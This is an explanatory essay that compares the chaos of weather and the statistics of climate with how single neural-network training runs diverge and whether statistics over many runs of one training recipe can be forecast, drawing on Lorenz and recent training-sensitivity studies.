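# Predicting populations of trained AI models: the comparison with weather and climate

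## Weather, climate and the argument about AI training

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular moment, and climate is the statistics of weather over a long period. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a given day a month from now, but climate scientists can make projections for decades ahead because those projections concern averages and frequencies. A disturbance that changes the order of warm and cold days can leave the averages unchanged.

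Training an AI model has something in common with the weather. Developers make a model by running a long automatic procedure that contains random choices, and if they run it again with different random choices, they get a different model. Perhaps nobody can predict everything that matters about one particular model, but the statistics over many models made in the same way may be as predictable as the climate. Anyone who wants to make claims about future AI systems needs to know whether this is true, and for which statistics. The argument borrows most of its ideas from meteorology, so the meteorology comes first.

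### How small errors grow

Much of what scientists know about the limits of weather forecasting goes back to Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1961 he restarted a simulation of a greatly simplified atmosphere from partway through an earlier run. According to *Chaos and Climate* (Annan and Connolley, 2005), he took the starting values from a printout that showed three figures, whereas the computer carried six. The two runs looked the same at first, but they drifted apart until they no longer resembled each other.

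Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed the effect in a system of only three equations. They describe, very crudely, a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top, so that it turns over: warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again. Three numbers give the state of the fluid. X stands for the strength of the circulation, Y for the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z for how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. Each number changes at a rate that depends on the present values:

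dX/dt = 10 (Y − X)

dY/dt = X (r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3) Z

The constant r measures how strongly the heating drives the fluid. Lorenz set it at 28, and steady circulation becomes unstable above about 24.7. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values always lead to the same future, but the computer's output looked haphazard. The circulation started from near rest, approached a steady flow, and swung about it in slowly growing oscillations for about 1,650 steps. It then reversed direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after two or three.

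Lorenz also gave a general reason why motion of this sort can't be predicted far ahead. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, the system would then follow nearly the same path as before, and the motion would repeat. Since the motion does not repeat, small differences must grow.

How fast they grow is easiest to see in a toy version that Lorenz made of his own results. He noticed that the height of each peak in Z fixed the height of the next one almost exactly, and he idealised the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below one half, double it; if it is above one half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Start one sequence at 0.300 and another at 0.301. After one step the gap between them is 0.002, then 0.004, then 0.008, and after seven steps it is 0.128, with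 one sequence at 0.400 and the other at 0.528. They now lie on opposite sides of one half, so the rule treats them differently and the steady doubling breaks off: the next step takes them to 0.800 and 0.944, a gap of only 0.144. From then on the gap swings up and down, reaching 0.576 after ten steps and shrinking to 0.048 after eleven. This is chaos in miniature: a fixed rule, bounded motion, and small differences that grow exponentially until they are no longer small. (Lorenz did not use the word in his 1963 paper, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out.)

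Exponential growth sets a harsh price on longer forecasts. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An initial error E₀ has then grown after t days to

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/2)

and the forecast becomes worthless when E(t) reaches some limit L, which happens after 2 × log₂(L/E₀) days. Now let the forecasters improve their instruments until the starting values are a thousand times more accurate. A thousand is almost exactly ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and ten doublings take twenty days. So a forecast that used to be good for ten days is now good for thirty. Another thousandfold improvement, a million in all, buys another twenty days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay on what chaos denies even to an unlimited intelligence, describe such returns as logarithmic.

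Two days is a realistic doubling time, though a pessimistic one. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that studies with large models of the atmosphere favoured a doubling time between two and four days. But the real atmosphere would not allow the extra twenty days in the example, for a reason that Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, traces to a paper Lorenz published in 1969. In the three-equation model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as he likes if he makes the initial error small enough. The atmosphere has motion on many scales at once, and errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms. Palmer takes a model that forecasts storms well for seven days and supposes that each halving of its grid spacing reveals errors that grow twice as fast. The first halving then adds three and a half days, the second adds one and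 three quarters, and even an endless series of halvings extends the forecast to fourteen days at most. Nobody has proved that the exact equations of fluid flow behave this way, though Lorenz also arrived at a limit of a few weeks.

### Climate as a distribution

Some predictions are still possible beyond that limit. Annan and Connolley point out that no one can predict the temperature in the English town of Swindon at nine in the morning on 23 July 2050, but everyone can be confident that Britain will be warmer in July of that year than in January. They compare this to a pot of boiling water. No one can predict where the next bubble will rise, but the water will be 100°C at normal pressure and about 90°C at an altitude of 2,500 metres.

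Annan and Connolley show the same thing in Lorenz's three equations. A small change to the starting values gives a completely different path, but the statistics over a long run are indistinguishable. Changing r, the heating, does change the statistics. When they raised r from 26 to 28 halfway through a run, the path looked much the same to the eye, but the average and range of Z both shifted. Raising r to 30 would shift them by the same amount again, and at 27 they would be halfway between their values at 26 and 28. Annan and Connolley warn against applying this result directly to the real climate, but it does refute the claim that chaotic weather must make the climate unpredictable.

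Lorenz defined climate as the statistics of an ensemble, or collection, of atmospheric states. He took the states from a long but finite period, because a climate defined over infinite time could never change. But when conditions drift, as they do over thirty years of rising carbon dioxide, even a finite period can contain several climates, and a single average mixes them together. Drótos and Bódai, in *On defining climate by means of an ensemble*, therefore run the same model many times under the same forcing (an outside condition that changes the statistics of the climate, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases) and take the distribution of the results at a single date.

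Drótos and Bódai's illustration uses a climate model of medium complexity in which carbon dioxide rises by 3.6 parts per million a year. From one state of the simulated atmosphere they produce 192 others by changing surface pressure by about a thousandth of a hectopascal, too little for standard instruments to detect. Eighty-four years later, the 192 runs give a range of temperatures for the same spot in the southern Pacific. Drótos and Bódai argue that this range is the spot's climate in that year only if it does not depend on how the runs were set up. Otherwise every research group would have its own "personal climate". The distribution seems to meet this condition, because a second ensemble, started about six centuries earlier, had practically the same average before the eighty-four years were over.

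Lorenz's 1975 paper is the usual reference for the difference between two kinds of question about future climate. A forecaster can start from present conditions and ask what comes next, such as whether the coming winter will be colder than normal or the coming century colder than this one. Answering this requires some part of the present state that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature. A forecaster can also ask how the climate's statistics would differ if conditions were different. Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide, and he stressed that an answer is not yet a prediction of the future, because it leaves open whether carbon dioxide will double.

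Lorenz distinguished two types of climatic prediction, "of the first kind" and "of the second kind". Later authors widened the first term to cover any forecast that starts from a known state, including ordinary weather forecasts. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses it that way for a forecast with the three-equation model. The argument about AI training relies on the distinction in this wider usage, between predicting a future state from the present one and predicting how statistics respond to changed conditions.

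### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, and the network's output is useless. Training improves the weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples from the training data, measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

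The *loss* is the average prediction error, and lower is better. A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and its error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The error is 1.39 if the model gave that word one chance in four, and 0.69 if it gave it one chance in two.

A *training run* is one complete execution of this procedure, from random weights to a trained model. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a paper on how sensitive training is to its starting point, describes a run in a form Lorenz would have recognised, as a rule applied to the weights, then to each successive result, for a set number of steps. The rule also takes in random factors at every step, including the choice of examples for the batch, random alterations to the examples, and tiny irregularities in the hardware. Lorenz's three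 equations contain no random factors, but this difference may not be fundamental, since Lorenz himself expected the ultimate climate models to contain random numbers.

A computer normally calculates its random numbers from a single starting number, the *seed*. The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data, so a developer can repeat those choices by reusing the seed. The hardware may still prevent an exact repetition of the run. As Raschka explains in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, some of the randomness is deliberate and some accidental.

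The *recipe* for a training run is everything about it except its randomness, including the data, the architecture (the network's layout), the network's size, the optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes of weights) and all the other settings. One recipe can give noticeably different models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes many runs of one recipe for recognising small pictures that differed only in the seed. The networks labelled 94.42% of the test pictures correctly on average, and some labelled more than 95% correctly. The *across-run variance* of a measured quantity is how much it differs between runs of the same recipe.

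In this comparison, the weights at a given training step correspond to the weather on a given day. The training recipe corresponds to the forcing, since a developer can change it from outside. The distribution over all the models that the recipe could produce corresponds to the climate.

### The argument, premise by premise

A brief search turned up no author who applies the comparison between weather and climate to training itself, so there is nobody to credit with the argument. *The Butterfly Effect* takes over the weather half, down to its title. Other writers have applied chaos theory to questions about AI, but with brains or the wider world in mind. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

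1. Single training runs diverge after tiny changes. Two runs of one recipe with different seeds, or with minutely different starting weights, end in different models.
2. Each recipe defines a distribution of models. This is the population of trained models that the recipe could produce, each with its probability.
3. Some statistics of that distribution are stable. A moderate number of runs is enough to estimate them, and another team with fresh seeds would arrive at nearly the same values.
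4. These statistics change regularly with scale and recipe, for instance along a smooth curve as the model or its training data grow.
5. Researchers can therefore forecast these statistics for recipes that nobody has run yet.

*The Butterfly Effect* provides some direct support for the claim that single runs diverge. It reports that even extremely small perturbations early in training reliably drive otherwise identical runs apart, though this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. In Lorenz's model, by contrast, a disturbance matters as much late as early. The argument's conclusion does not depend on divergence, which only explains why anyone should settle for forecasting statistics. If runs never diverged, a forecast of the statistics would be just as good, and it would also predict the individual model.

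A training recipe determines a distribution of models almost by definition, because it includes the rule for drawing the starting weights, so anyone who follows it draws from the same distribution. Climate science is in a harder position, since Drótos and Bódai have to worry about whether their ensemble still depends on how it began. Dice may be a better comparison. Penn State's *Weather Forecasts End, But Climate Forecasts Continue*, a university course page, points out that anyone can predict the average of many rolls, even though no one can predict a single roll. The page also has a song about a wheel of fortune, in which widening the winning wedge makes more spins land on it but leaves each spin as hard to predict as before. Changing a recipe is like widening the wedge because it changes how often each outcome occurs.

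The argument therefore depends mostly on stability and regularity, which are empirical questions that only repeated runs can settle. The third premise is that "some" statistics are stable, without specifying which, and the conclusion applies only to those statistics. Average loss might be stable while the frequency of some rare and harmful behaviour is not.

Regular change also does not guarantee an accurate forecast. A curve may fit every recipe that researchers have tried and still fail for the next one, which is usually larger. Lorenz raised the same worry about climate models in 1975. Some of them used a simple formula, fitted to observations, for the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects at a given temperature. He noted that all the standard observations came from a warm period between ice ages, so no one could be sure that the formula would hold during an ice age.

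Even a successful forecast is conditional, like Lorenz's carbon dioxide example. It gives the statistics that would result if someone used a certain recipe. To predict the models of a future year, a forecaster also has to predict which recipes developers will choose, and he can't infer that from regularities in training, however strong they are.

### When the statistics themselves are unpredictable

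A chaotic system does not necessarily have a predictable climate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, discusses this problem for human brains in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Some neurons and networks of neurons behave chaotically, and their activity typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that an exact copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. Behaviour could still be predictable if it depends on the statistics of the chaos and those statistics are stationary and not multistable.

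Heninger and Johnson, who wrote the page, define the terms in their companion essay. Chaos is non-stationary if the statistical distribution changes unpredictably over time. It is multistable if the system can behave in statistically different ways depending on how it starts. They argue that no one can reliably predict the statistics in either case, although a few patterns may persist, such as how a turbulent fluid spreads its energy over large and small eddies. They leave open whether brains meet these conditions.

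Neither condition was meant for training, so both need some adapting. A fixed recipe of data, code and settings will define the same distribution next year, but developers keep revising their recipes. The counterpart of a non-stationary climate would be a statistic that changes erratically when the size of the model or the mix of data changes a little. Such a statistic would break the fourth premise, even if researchers had measured it precisely for the recipes they tried.

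In training, multistability can take the more familiar form of a bimodal distribution, in which runs of one recipe fall into two separate clusters, such as those that learned a certain skill and those that did not. The average over all runs then describes a model that hardly any run produces. This is less of a problem than it would be in a brain or an atmosphere, because the proportion of runs in each cluster is itself a statistic of the population. If three runs in ten learn the skill, researchers can estimate that proportion with more runs.

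Researchers can study a population of trained models only if they can afford the training runs. Lorenz considered the climate version of this problem in 1975. He called a system transitive if its dynamics lead to one set of long-term statistics, and intransitive if two or more sets are physically possible, in which case chance may decide which one prevails forever. Some of the simplest climate models of his day were intransitive, with one steady state like the present climate and another like an ice age. He did not know which class the Earth belongs to, and nobody can run the Earth a second time to find out. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its date, is in nearly the same position, because such a model is usually the product of a single very expensive run. If the training recipe has two clusters of outcomes, the developer can at best know the odds of each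 in advance.

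## How a tiny change alters a training run

The first premise is that single training runs diverge after tiny changes. A proper test needs two runs that are identical except for one very small difference. Two ordinary runs with different seeds are a poor test because they start from different weights and go through the data in a different order, so it would be surprising if they ended in the same place.

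Devin Kwok, Gül Sena Altıntaş and two colleagues carried out such a test in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and changed the copy's weights very slightly. Then they trained both networks to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same random alterations to the examples and with the hardware set to give repeatable results. Without the change to the weights, the two networks finished identical, so any difference at the end must come from that change and what training did to it.

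### The loss barrier

The simplest way to compare the two trained networks is to measure the distance between their weights, but the distance alone says little about whether they found different solutions. Kwok and colleagues relied mainly on the *loss barrier*. Write θ and θ′ for the two sets of trained weights, and ℓ for the loss on the training data. A mixture of the two networks has the weights αθ + (1 − α)θ′, where α lies between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of the mixture exceeds the same mixture of the two losses:

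B = max over α of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

An imaginary network with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)² has two perfect solutions, w = 1 and w = −1. If two runs end at different solutions, their halfway mixture is w = 0, where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. If both runs end at w = 1, the barrier is 0.

Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape in which height is error and training moves downhill. A barrier is a ridge on the straight line between the two networks. If there is no barrier, the networks are normally in the same valley. Barriers matter in practice because some developers combine models by averaging their weights, and the average is a good model only if no ridge lies between them.

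### What one weight can do

The main experiments used ResNet-20, a twenty-layer network, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Training took 25,000 steps, and the trained networks classified about 89% of the test pictures correctly. At the very start of training, a change to one weight was enough to produce a barrier, though the change was smaller than the irregularities that hardware normally introduces.

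The sensitivity fell early in training. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same small disturbances after 125 steps, 0.5% of the way through, they found much lower barriers. Past the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth of the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

It seems more likely that the disturbed networks had learned something different than that they had stored the same thing in a different order. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, but it rearranges the weights and can create a barrier. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line the two networks up again, and the barriers did not shrink. A better search might have found one, but similar searches do lower the barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. The networks' internal representations also differed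 more where the barriers were higher.

Training was less sensitive to tiny changes in wider networks with fewer layers, and in networks with a longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate (the size of the steps) rises gradually. Combining the two reduced sensitivity further, but disturbances at the very start of training still produced a barrier. The effects of batch size and weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, remain unclear because Kwok and colleagues give contradictory accounts of them in their main text and appendix.

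Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested an even smaller change. At the start of training, they changed one weight by the smallest amount that the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without this kind of change. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three. Yet after 500 epochs, at the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%.

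They then repeated the single-bit change in a hundred runs. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 when they varied every source of randomness, including the starting weights. The bit-changed networks also disagreed with one another about individual pictures almost as often as fully independent networks did. In this setting, a very small random change makes training runs vary nearly as much as a new seed does.

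Linear models, which have no hidden layers, stayed almost exactly on their original course throughout training after a single-bit change, and none of their test predictions changed. Their loss is shaped like a single bowl, so training moves toward the same minimum with or without the change. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable again.

### Does the sensitivity fade?

Summers and Dinneen also tested timing by training networks identically for 50 epochs before letting the randomness differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness differed from the start, and the variation shrank only gradually as the differences were introduced later. This result seems at first to contradict the later one.

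One difference is that their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once. This can't be the whole explanation, because earlier experiments with continuing randomness also found that barriers disappear after the first few epochs. The choice of measure probably matters more. Networks in the same valley can still give different answers, so the early part of training may determine which valley a network ends up in but leave many of its answers undecided.

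Some of the results on fine-tuning fit this reading. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues took a larger image network trained on a hundred classes of pictures and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late stage of the first training, disturbances of up to 1% left no measurable barrier between the two copies. Their weights still ended far apart, at a distance of about 40 on the scale used, and a disturbance a thousand times smaller gave nearly the same distance.

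More pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, does not always make a language model steadier. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They found the same tendency in OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining can fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result also averages only two runs.

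Sensitivity does not always fade steadily during pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and disturbed it at ten different points, with disturbances as small as a millionth. The disturbed and undisturbed copies then trained on the same data. A weight disturbance of 0.00001 at step 2,000 changed the model's first choice of next word or word fragment in 35.7% of cases within 200 steps, although the loss hardly changed. The same disturbance at step 4,000 had little effect. With two other seeds, the most sensitive points were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

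A language model can pass through a period of sensitivity to small changes well after training starts, and the timing differs between runs. How much this matters for large models is less certain. When Liu and colleagues continued training a released model with 1.5 billion weights, their disturbances changed only about 2.3% of its top predictions.

### Tiny changes to the recipe

The runs in each of these pairs shared a recipe, but a developer can also make a tiny change to part of the recipe, such as the learning rate. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot, the weights grow without limit and training fails. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) examines the shape of the border between the learning rates that work and those that don't.

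His basic network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights in two layers, and each layer had its own learning rate. He trained it for 500 steps at each point on a fine grid of the two rates, always from the same starting weights and on the same data, and coloured each point by whether training succeeded. Then he enlarged part of the border between success and failure and repeated the experiment there, doubling the magnification about fifty times. New detail kept appearing until he reached the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The border is a *fractal*, a shape with fine structure at every scale, and near it a change in the tenth decimal place of a learning rate can determine whether training succeeds.

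Sohl-Dickstein got the idea from the Mandelbrot set. To draw it, one chooses a number c, starts with z = 0, and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. The results stay bounded for some values of c and grow without limit for others, and the border between the two groups is a fractal. Training also applies one rule repeatedly to its own output. In a blog post, *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals*, he adds that the best learning rates usually lie close to the border between rates that work and rates that fail, since developers want the largest steps that still work.

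Sohl-Dickstein saw the fractal structure only at the border, so a small change is much less risky for a developer who stays well inside the region where training works. He also notes that some stretches of the border are smooth. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the last layer learns, and ordinary algebra gives the exact course of training.

The fractal border threatens the fourth premise, that statistics change regularly with the recipe, more than it threatens the first. A later experiment, reported in Torkamandi's *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), is encouraging on this point. He found a similar border for a small language model of 95,973 weights, trained on Shakespeare. He gave each run a score between −1 and 1 for how well it converged and counted how often each score occurred. The counts were nearly the same whether neighbouring learning rates on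 his grid differed by about 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹¹. The outcome at a given point was unpredictable from its neighbours, but the share of successful runs in a patch was a good predictor of the share in a much smaller patch within it. Other stretches of the border had a visibly different structure, so this result does not extend to the whole border. The experiment also varied the recipe while keeping one fixed set of starting weights, so it gives no direct evidence about variation between seeds.

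A change in the recipe can have a large effect or surprisingly little. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall scale of the random starting weights by a factor of 25 and trained ten networks at each scale. With plain gradient descent and small steps, the networks at every scale averaged at least 99.5% accuracy on their training pictures, but accuracy on test pictures fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made hardly any difference.

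A network with two weights shows how training can preserve a trace of its starting point. Let the output be abx, where x is the input and a and b are the weights, and let the loss be (abx − y)², where y is the right answer. If the steps are extremely small, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −2(abx − y)bx

db/dt = −2(abx − y)ax

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so the imbalance a² − b² never changes. With x = y = 1, a run from a = b = 0.1 ends at a = b = 1, while a run from a = 2 and b = 0 ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Both runs fit the data perfectly, but they end at different weights because they started with different imbalances. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance towards zero, and larger, noisier steps also reduce it.

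Das and colleagues found roughly this in real networks. With a standard recipe of larger steps, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), weight decay and random alterations to the pictures, the scale of the starting weights made no measurable difference, and accuracy rose to 94.2%. The optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, removed most of the difference even with small steps.

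Das and colleagues compared averages over ten seeds, so their result is consistent with the finding that one weight can redirect a run. The average can stop depending on the starting scale even while individual networks diverge. Drótos and Bódai set a similar condition for a climate ensemble, that its distribution must not depend on how the runs were set up. A good training recipe seems to meet that condition for average accuracy, at least in image networks of this kind, whereas with a poor recipe average accuracy still depends heavily on the setup.

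### Is training chaotic?

The usual test for chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two paths start a very small distance d₀ apart, then after t steps their distance is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀ × e^(λt)

for as long as it stays small. With a negative exponent the paths come together. With a positive one they separate exponentially, which *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes as the mark of a chaotic system. In Lorenz's doubling rule, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

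Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in ResNet-20 and found none in either the distance between the weights or the barriers. The size of the disturbance made almost no difference to the curves, whereas under the formula above, a disturbance ten times larger should give ten times the distance until the growth levels off. An exponential phase might have ended too early to show up in their measurements, but the formula clearly doesn't describe most of the run.

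Other experiments did find exponential growth. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) reports an average exponent of about 0.33 at a learning rate of 1, from 500 starting points with disturbances of about 10⁻⁸. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports clear exponential growth for about thirty epochs in a simple type of network. Whether the exponent was positive depended on the starting weights and the learning rate, and training was most efficient near the learning rate at which every starting point became sensitive to tiny changes. Sohl-Dickstein similarly remarked that the best settings lie close to those at which training fails.

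It seems fair to say that training can have a chaotic phase, but it is harder to justify calling the whole process chaotic, because the strict concept applies to motion that continues indefinitely under a fixed rule. A training run, unlike Lorenz's fluid, stops, usually after its steps have become very small. In this respect too, it is more like a thrown die, which comes to rest, than like the weather. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the rule for updating the weights also changes during training, and that the random choice of examples keeps adding randomness to the updates. Researchers can still compute an exponent over a limited stretch of training, but Liu and colleagues note that the result depends on the length of the stretch, the direction of the disturbance and how distance is measured.

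The argument about populations does not depend on whether the runs diverge. If a measured quantity has standard deviation s across runs, its average over n independent runs typically differs from the true average by about s/√n. This formula contains no Lyapunov exponent and requires only that the runs be independent draws from one distribution with a finite spread.

This sensitivity matters when forecasting an individual model, because a trial run that differs slightly from the real one may produce a different model. Early in training, even a difference in rounding can be enough.

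This sensitivity also affects how researchers collect their sample of runs. On CIFAR-10, a hundred runs that each changed a single bit in the same starting weights had nearly the same spread as a hundred runs with new seeds. On the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, Summers and Dinneen found that predictions differed on 0.30% of the test pictures between bit-changed networks, and on 0.56% between fully independent ones. Branching many runs off one half-trained network would take less compute, but most of them would probably stay in the same valley of the loss landscape, so their spread could make the recipe look more predictable than it is.

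## What a population of trained models is

Anyone who repeats a training run has to decide what population the runs are a sample of. Suppose a developer trains a network ten times and finds accuracies between 63% and 67%. The developer could use this range to forecast the accuracy of further runs of the same recipe, runs of similar recipes, or the models that rival companies will release next year. The argument's second premise, that each recipe defines a distribution of models, supports only the first of these forecasts.

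### Runs of one recipe

Running a recipe A produces a model M(A, s), where s is all the random choices in the run, including any from the hardware. The population is the distribution of M(A, s) when A is fixed and s varies randomly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* uses nearly the same definition, in which running a recipe once draws one model from the distribution that the recipe induces.

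Any measurement q on a model, such as its accuracy on a test, then has a mean and a variance over the population:

μ_A = E[q(M(A, s))]

σ_A² = E[(q(M(A, s)) − μ_A)²]

Here E is the average over the random choices. The same notation covers yes-or-no properties. For example, if q is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, μ_A is the probability of failure.

A program that takes a 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion runs of one recipe, so nobody will ever see the whole population. But training with a new, randomly chosen seed draws another member from it.

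The boundary between the recipe and the randomness is less obvious. Developers usually try several learning rates and other settings before choosing, and a second search might end with different settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore treat the result of the whole procedure, including the search, as a random variable. On five tasks, they varied each source of randomness within training 200 times and repeated each automatic search for settings 20 times. Redrawing the training data caused more variance than the starting weights did, while the searches caused about as much on average as the starting weights. A population of runs with fixed settings is therefore narrower than one in which each run begins with a new search. Either can be the right population to study, but a forecaster has to specify which one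 the forecast covers.

### A range of recipes

The computer's random number generator determines the probability of each seed. Recipes have no comparable source of probabilities, so a researcher has to state which recipes belong to the population and how much weight each has.

The choice of which population of recipes to study can change the conclusion about whether a design change helps. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) trained small language models with 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five optional design changes, using two seeds for each combination. One of the changes was a gate on the output of the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. Adding only the gate to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019, several times the difference that a new seed typically makes. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate made almost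 no difference.

The *law of total variance* separates the effect of the recipe from the effect of the seed:

Var(q) = Var(μ_A) + E[σ_A²]

In words, the variance over the whole population is the variance of the recipes' averages plus the average variance within a recipe.

Suppose three hypothetical recipes are equally likely and have mean accuracies of 60, 65 and 70, with a standard deviation of 1 between seeds within each recipe. The recipe means differ from the overall mean by −5, 0 and 5, so their variance is (25 + 0 + 25)/3, or about 16.7. Variation between seeds adds 1, so the total variance is 17.7, and the recipe accounts for 16.7/17.7, or about 94%, of it. Knowing which recipe a developer used can reduce a forecaster's typical error from 4.2 points to 1.

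The 94% figure depends on how much the recipes differ. If their averages were 64, 65 and 66, the recipe would explain only 40% of the variance, even though the seeds would matter as much as before. Sengupta's published results imply a standard deviation of about 0.06 between the average losses of his 16 combinations, compared with 0.0036 between runs of the same combination, so the recipe explains more than 99% of the variance.

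Other quantities depend mostly on the seed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight training runs that used the same ordinary language-model recipe and differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five runs ended with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, which counted as failures.

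Suppose the runs of three recipes fail with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%. A yes-or-no quantity with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the average variance within a recipe is (0.16 + 0.21 + 0.24)/3, or 0.203. The variance between the recipes is only 0.007, so the recipe explains about 3% of the total. Knowing the recipe hardly helps to predict whether a particular run will fail, but it matters a great deal to someone planning a thousand runs, who should expect 200 failures with the first recipe and 400 with the third. Forecasts of population statistics can therefore be accurate even when the recipe explains little of the variance between single runs.

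A developer choosing between recipes cares about both parts of the variance. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared small models trained on 25 different collections of text. Scores on the HellaSwag benchmark fluctuated little but were close together, while scores on ARC Challenge were further apart but noisier. For each benchmark, the researchers divided the gap between the best and worst models by the noise. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the better of two small models came from the recipe that was also better at a larger size. Neither the gap nor the noise alone predicted this well.

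### Successive models from competing developers

Many forecasts about AI concern the models that companies will release over the coming years. In principle, a forecaster can apply the law of total variance again to split the variance between recipes into variance between developers and variance between the recipes of one developer. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) similarly applies the law twice to find the sources of noise in training one type of model. But the law requires probabilities, and nobody knows the probabilities of future recipes. Developers keep what worked, copy what rivals publish, and move to larger models when they can afford them, so their recipes are not random draws.

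A forecast depends on the population it covers, as the three invented recipes show. Suppose many runs have established a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 1 for the middle recipe, and the scores follow a bell curve. A new run of this recipe has about a 95% chance of scoring between 63 and 67. If someone picks one of the three recipes at random, the chance of a score in that range falls to about 32%. The three recipes give no probability for a competitor's next model, because the competitor may use a different recipe.

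More seeds would make the forecast for the middle recipe more precise, but they would not help with the forecast for the competitor. Trends across released models may support that second forecast.

### One run and many copies of the Earth

Climate scientists have one advantage over people who study training, because a single planet under constant outside conditions would eventually pass through the whole range of its weather. A long enough record would then give the same statistics as a large ensemble. Drótos and Bódai stress that the two match only when there is no forcing or the forcing repeats regularly.

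A training run never has steady conditions in this sense. The network starts out useless and ends up trained, so an average over its steps doesn't describe a model that anyone would use. Running it for longer does not help, because a network seems to stay in the valley of the loss landscape that it entered early on. A run of any length therefore provides only one draw from the population.

A single training run may still give a hint of how wide the population is. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with about a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks on which the runs differed a lot also tended to be those on which a single model's score fluctuated a lot near the end of training. Across benchmarks, the size of these late fluctuations accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation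 in noise from data order. Heineman and colleagues use the fluctuations as a substitute for repeated runs, which they consider too expensive for large models. The fluctuations don't reveal whether a model is typical of its population. The evidence for the substitute also comes from repeated runs at one size, so using it for much larger models assumes that the relationship holds there too.

The ensemble definition of climate that Drótos and Bódai use is a closer counterpart to a population of trained models. It belongs to the theory of parallel climate realisations, which Tél and colleagues review. In this theory, many copies of the Earth run under the same forcing but start with different weather. Training runs of one recipe correspond to these copies. The definition does not require steady conditions, so it still works when everything changes during a run.

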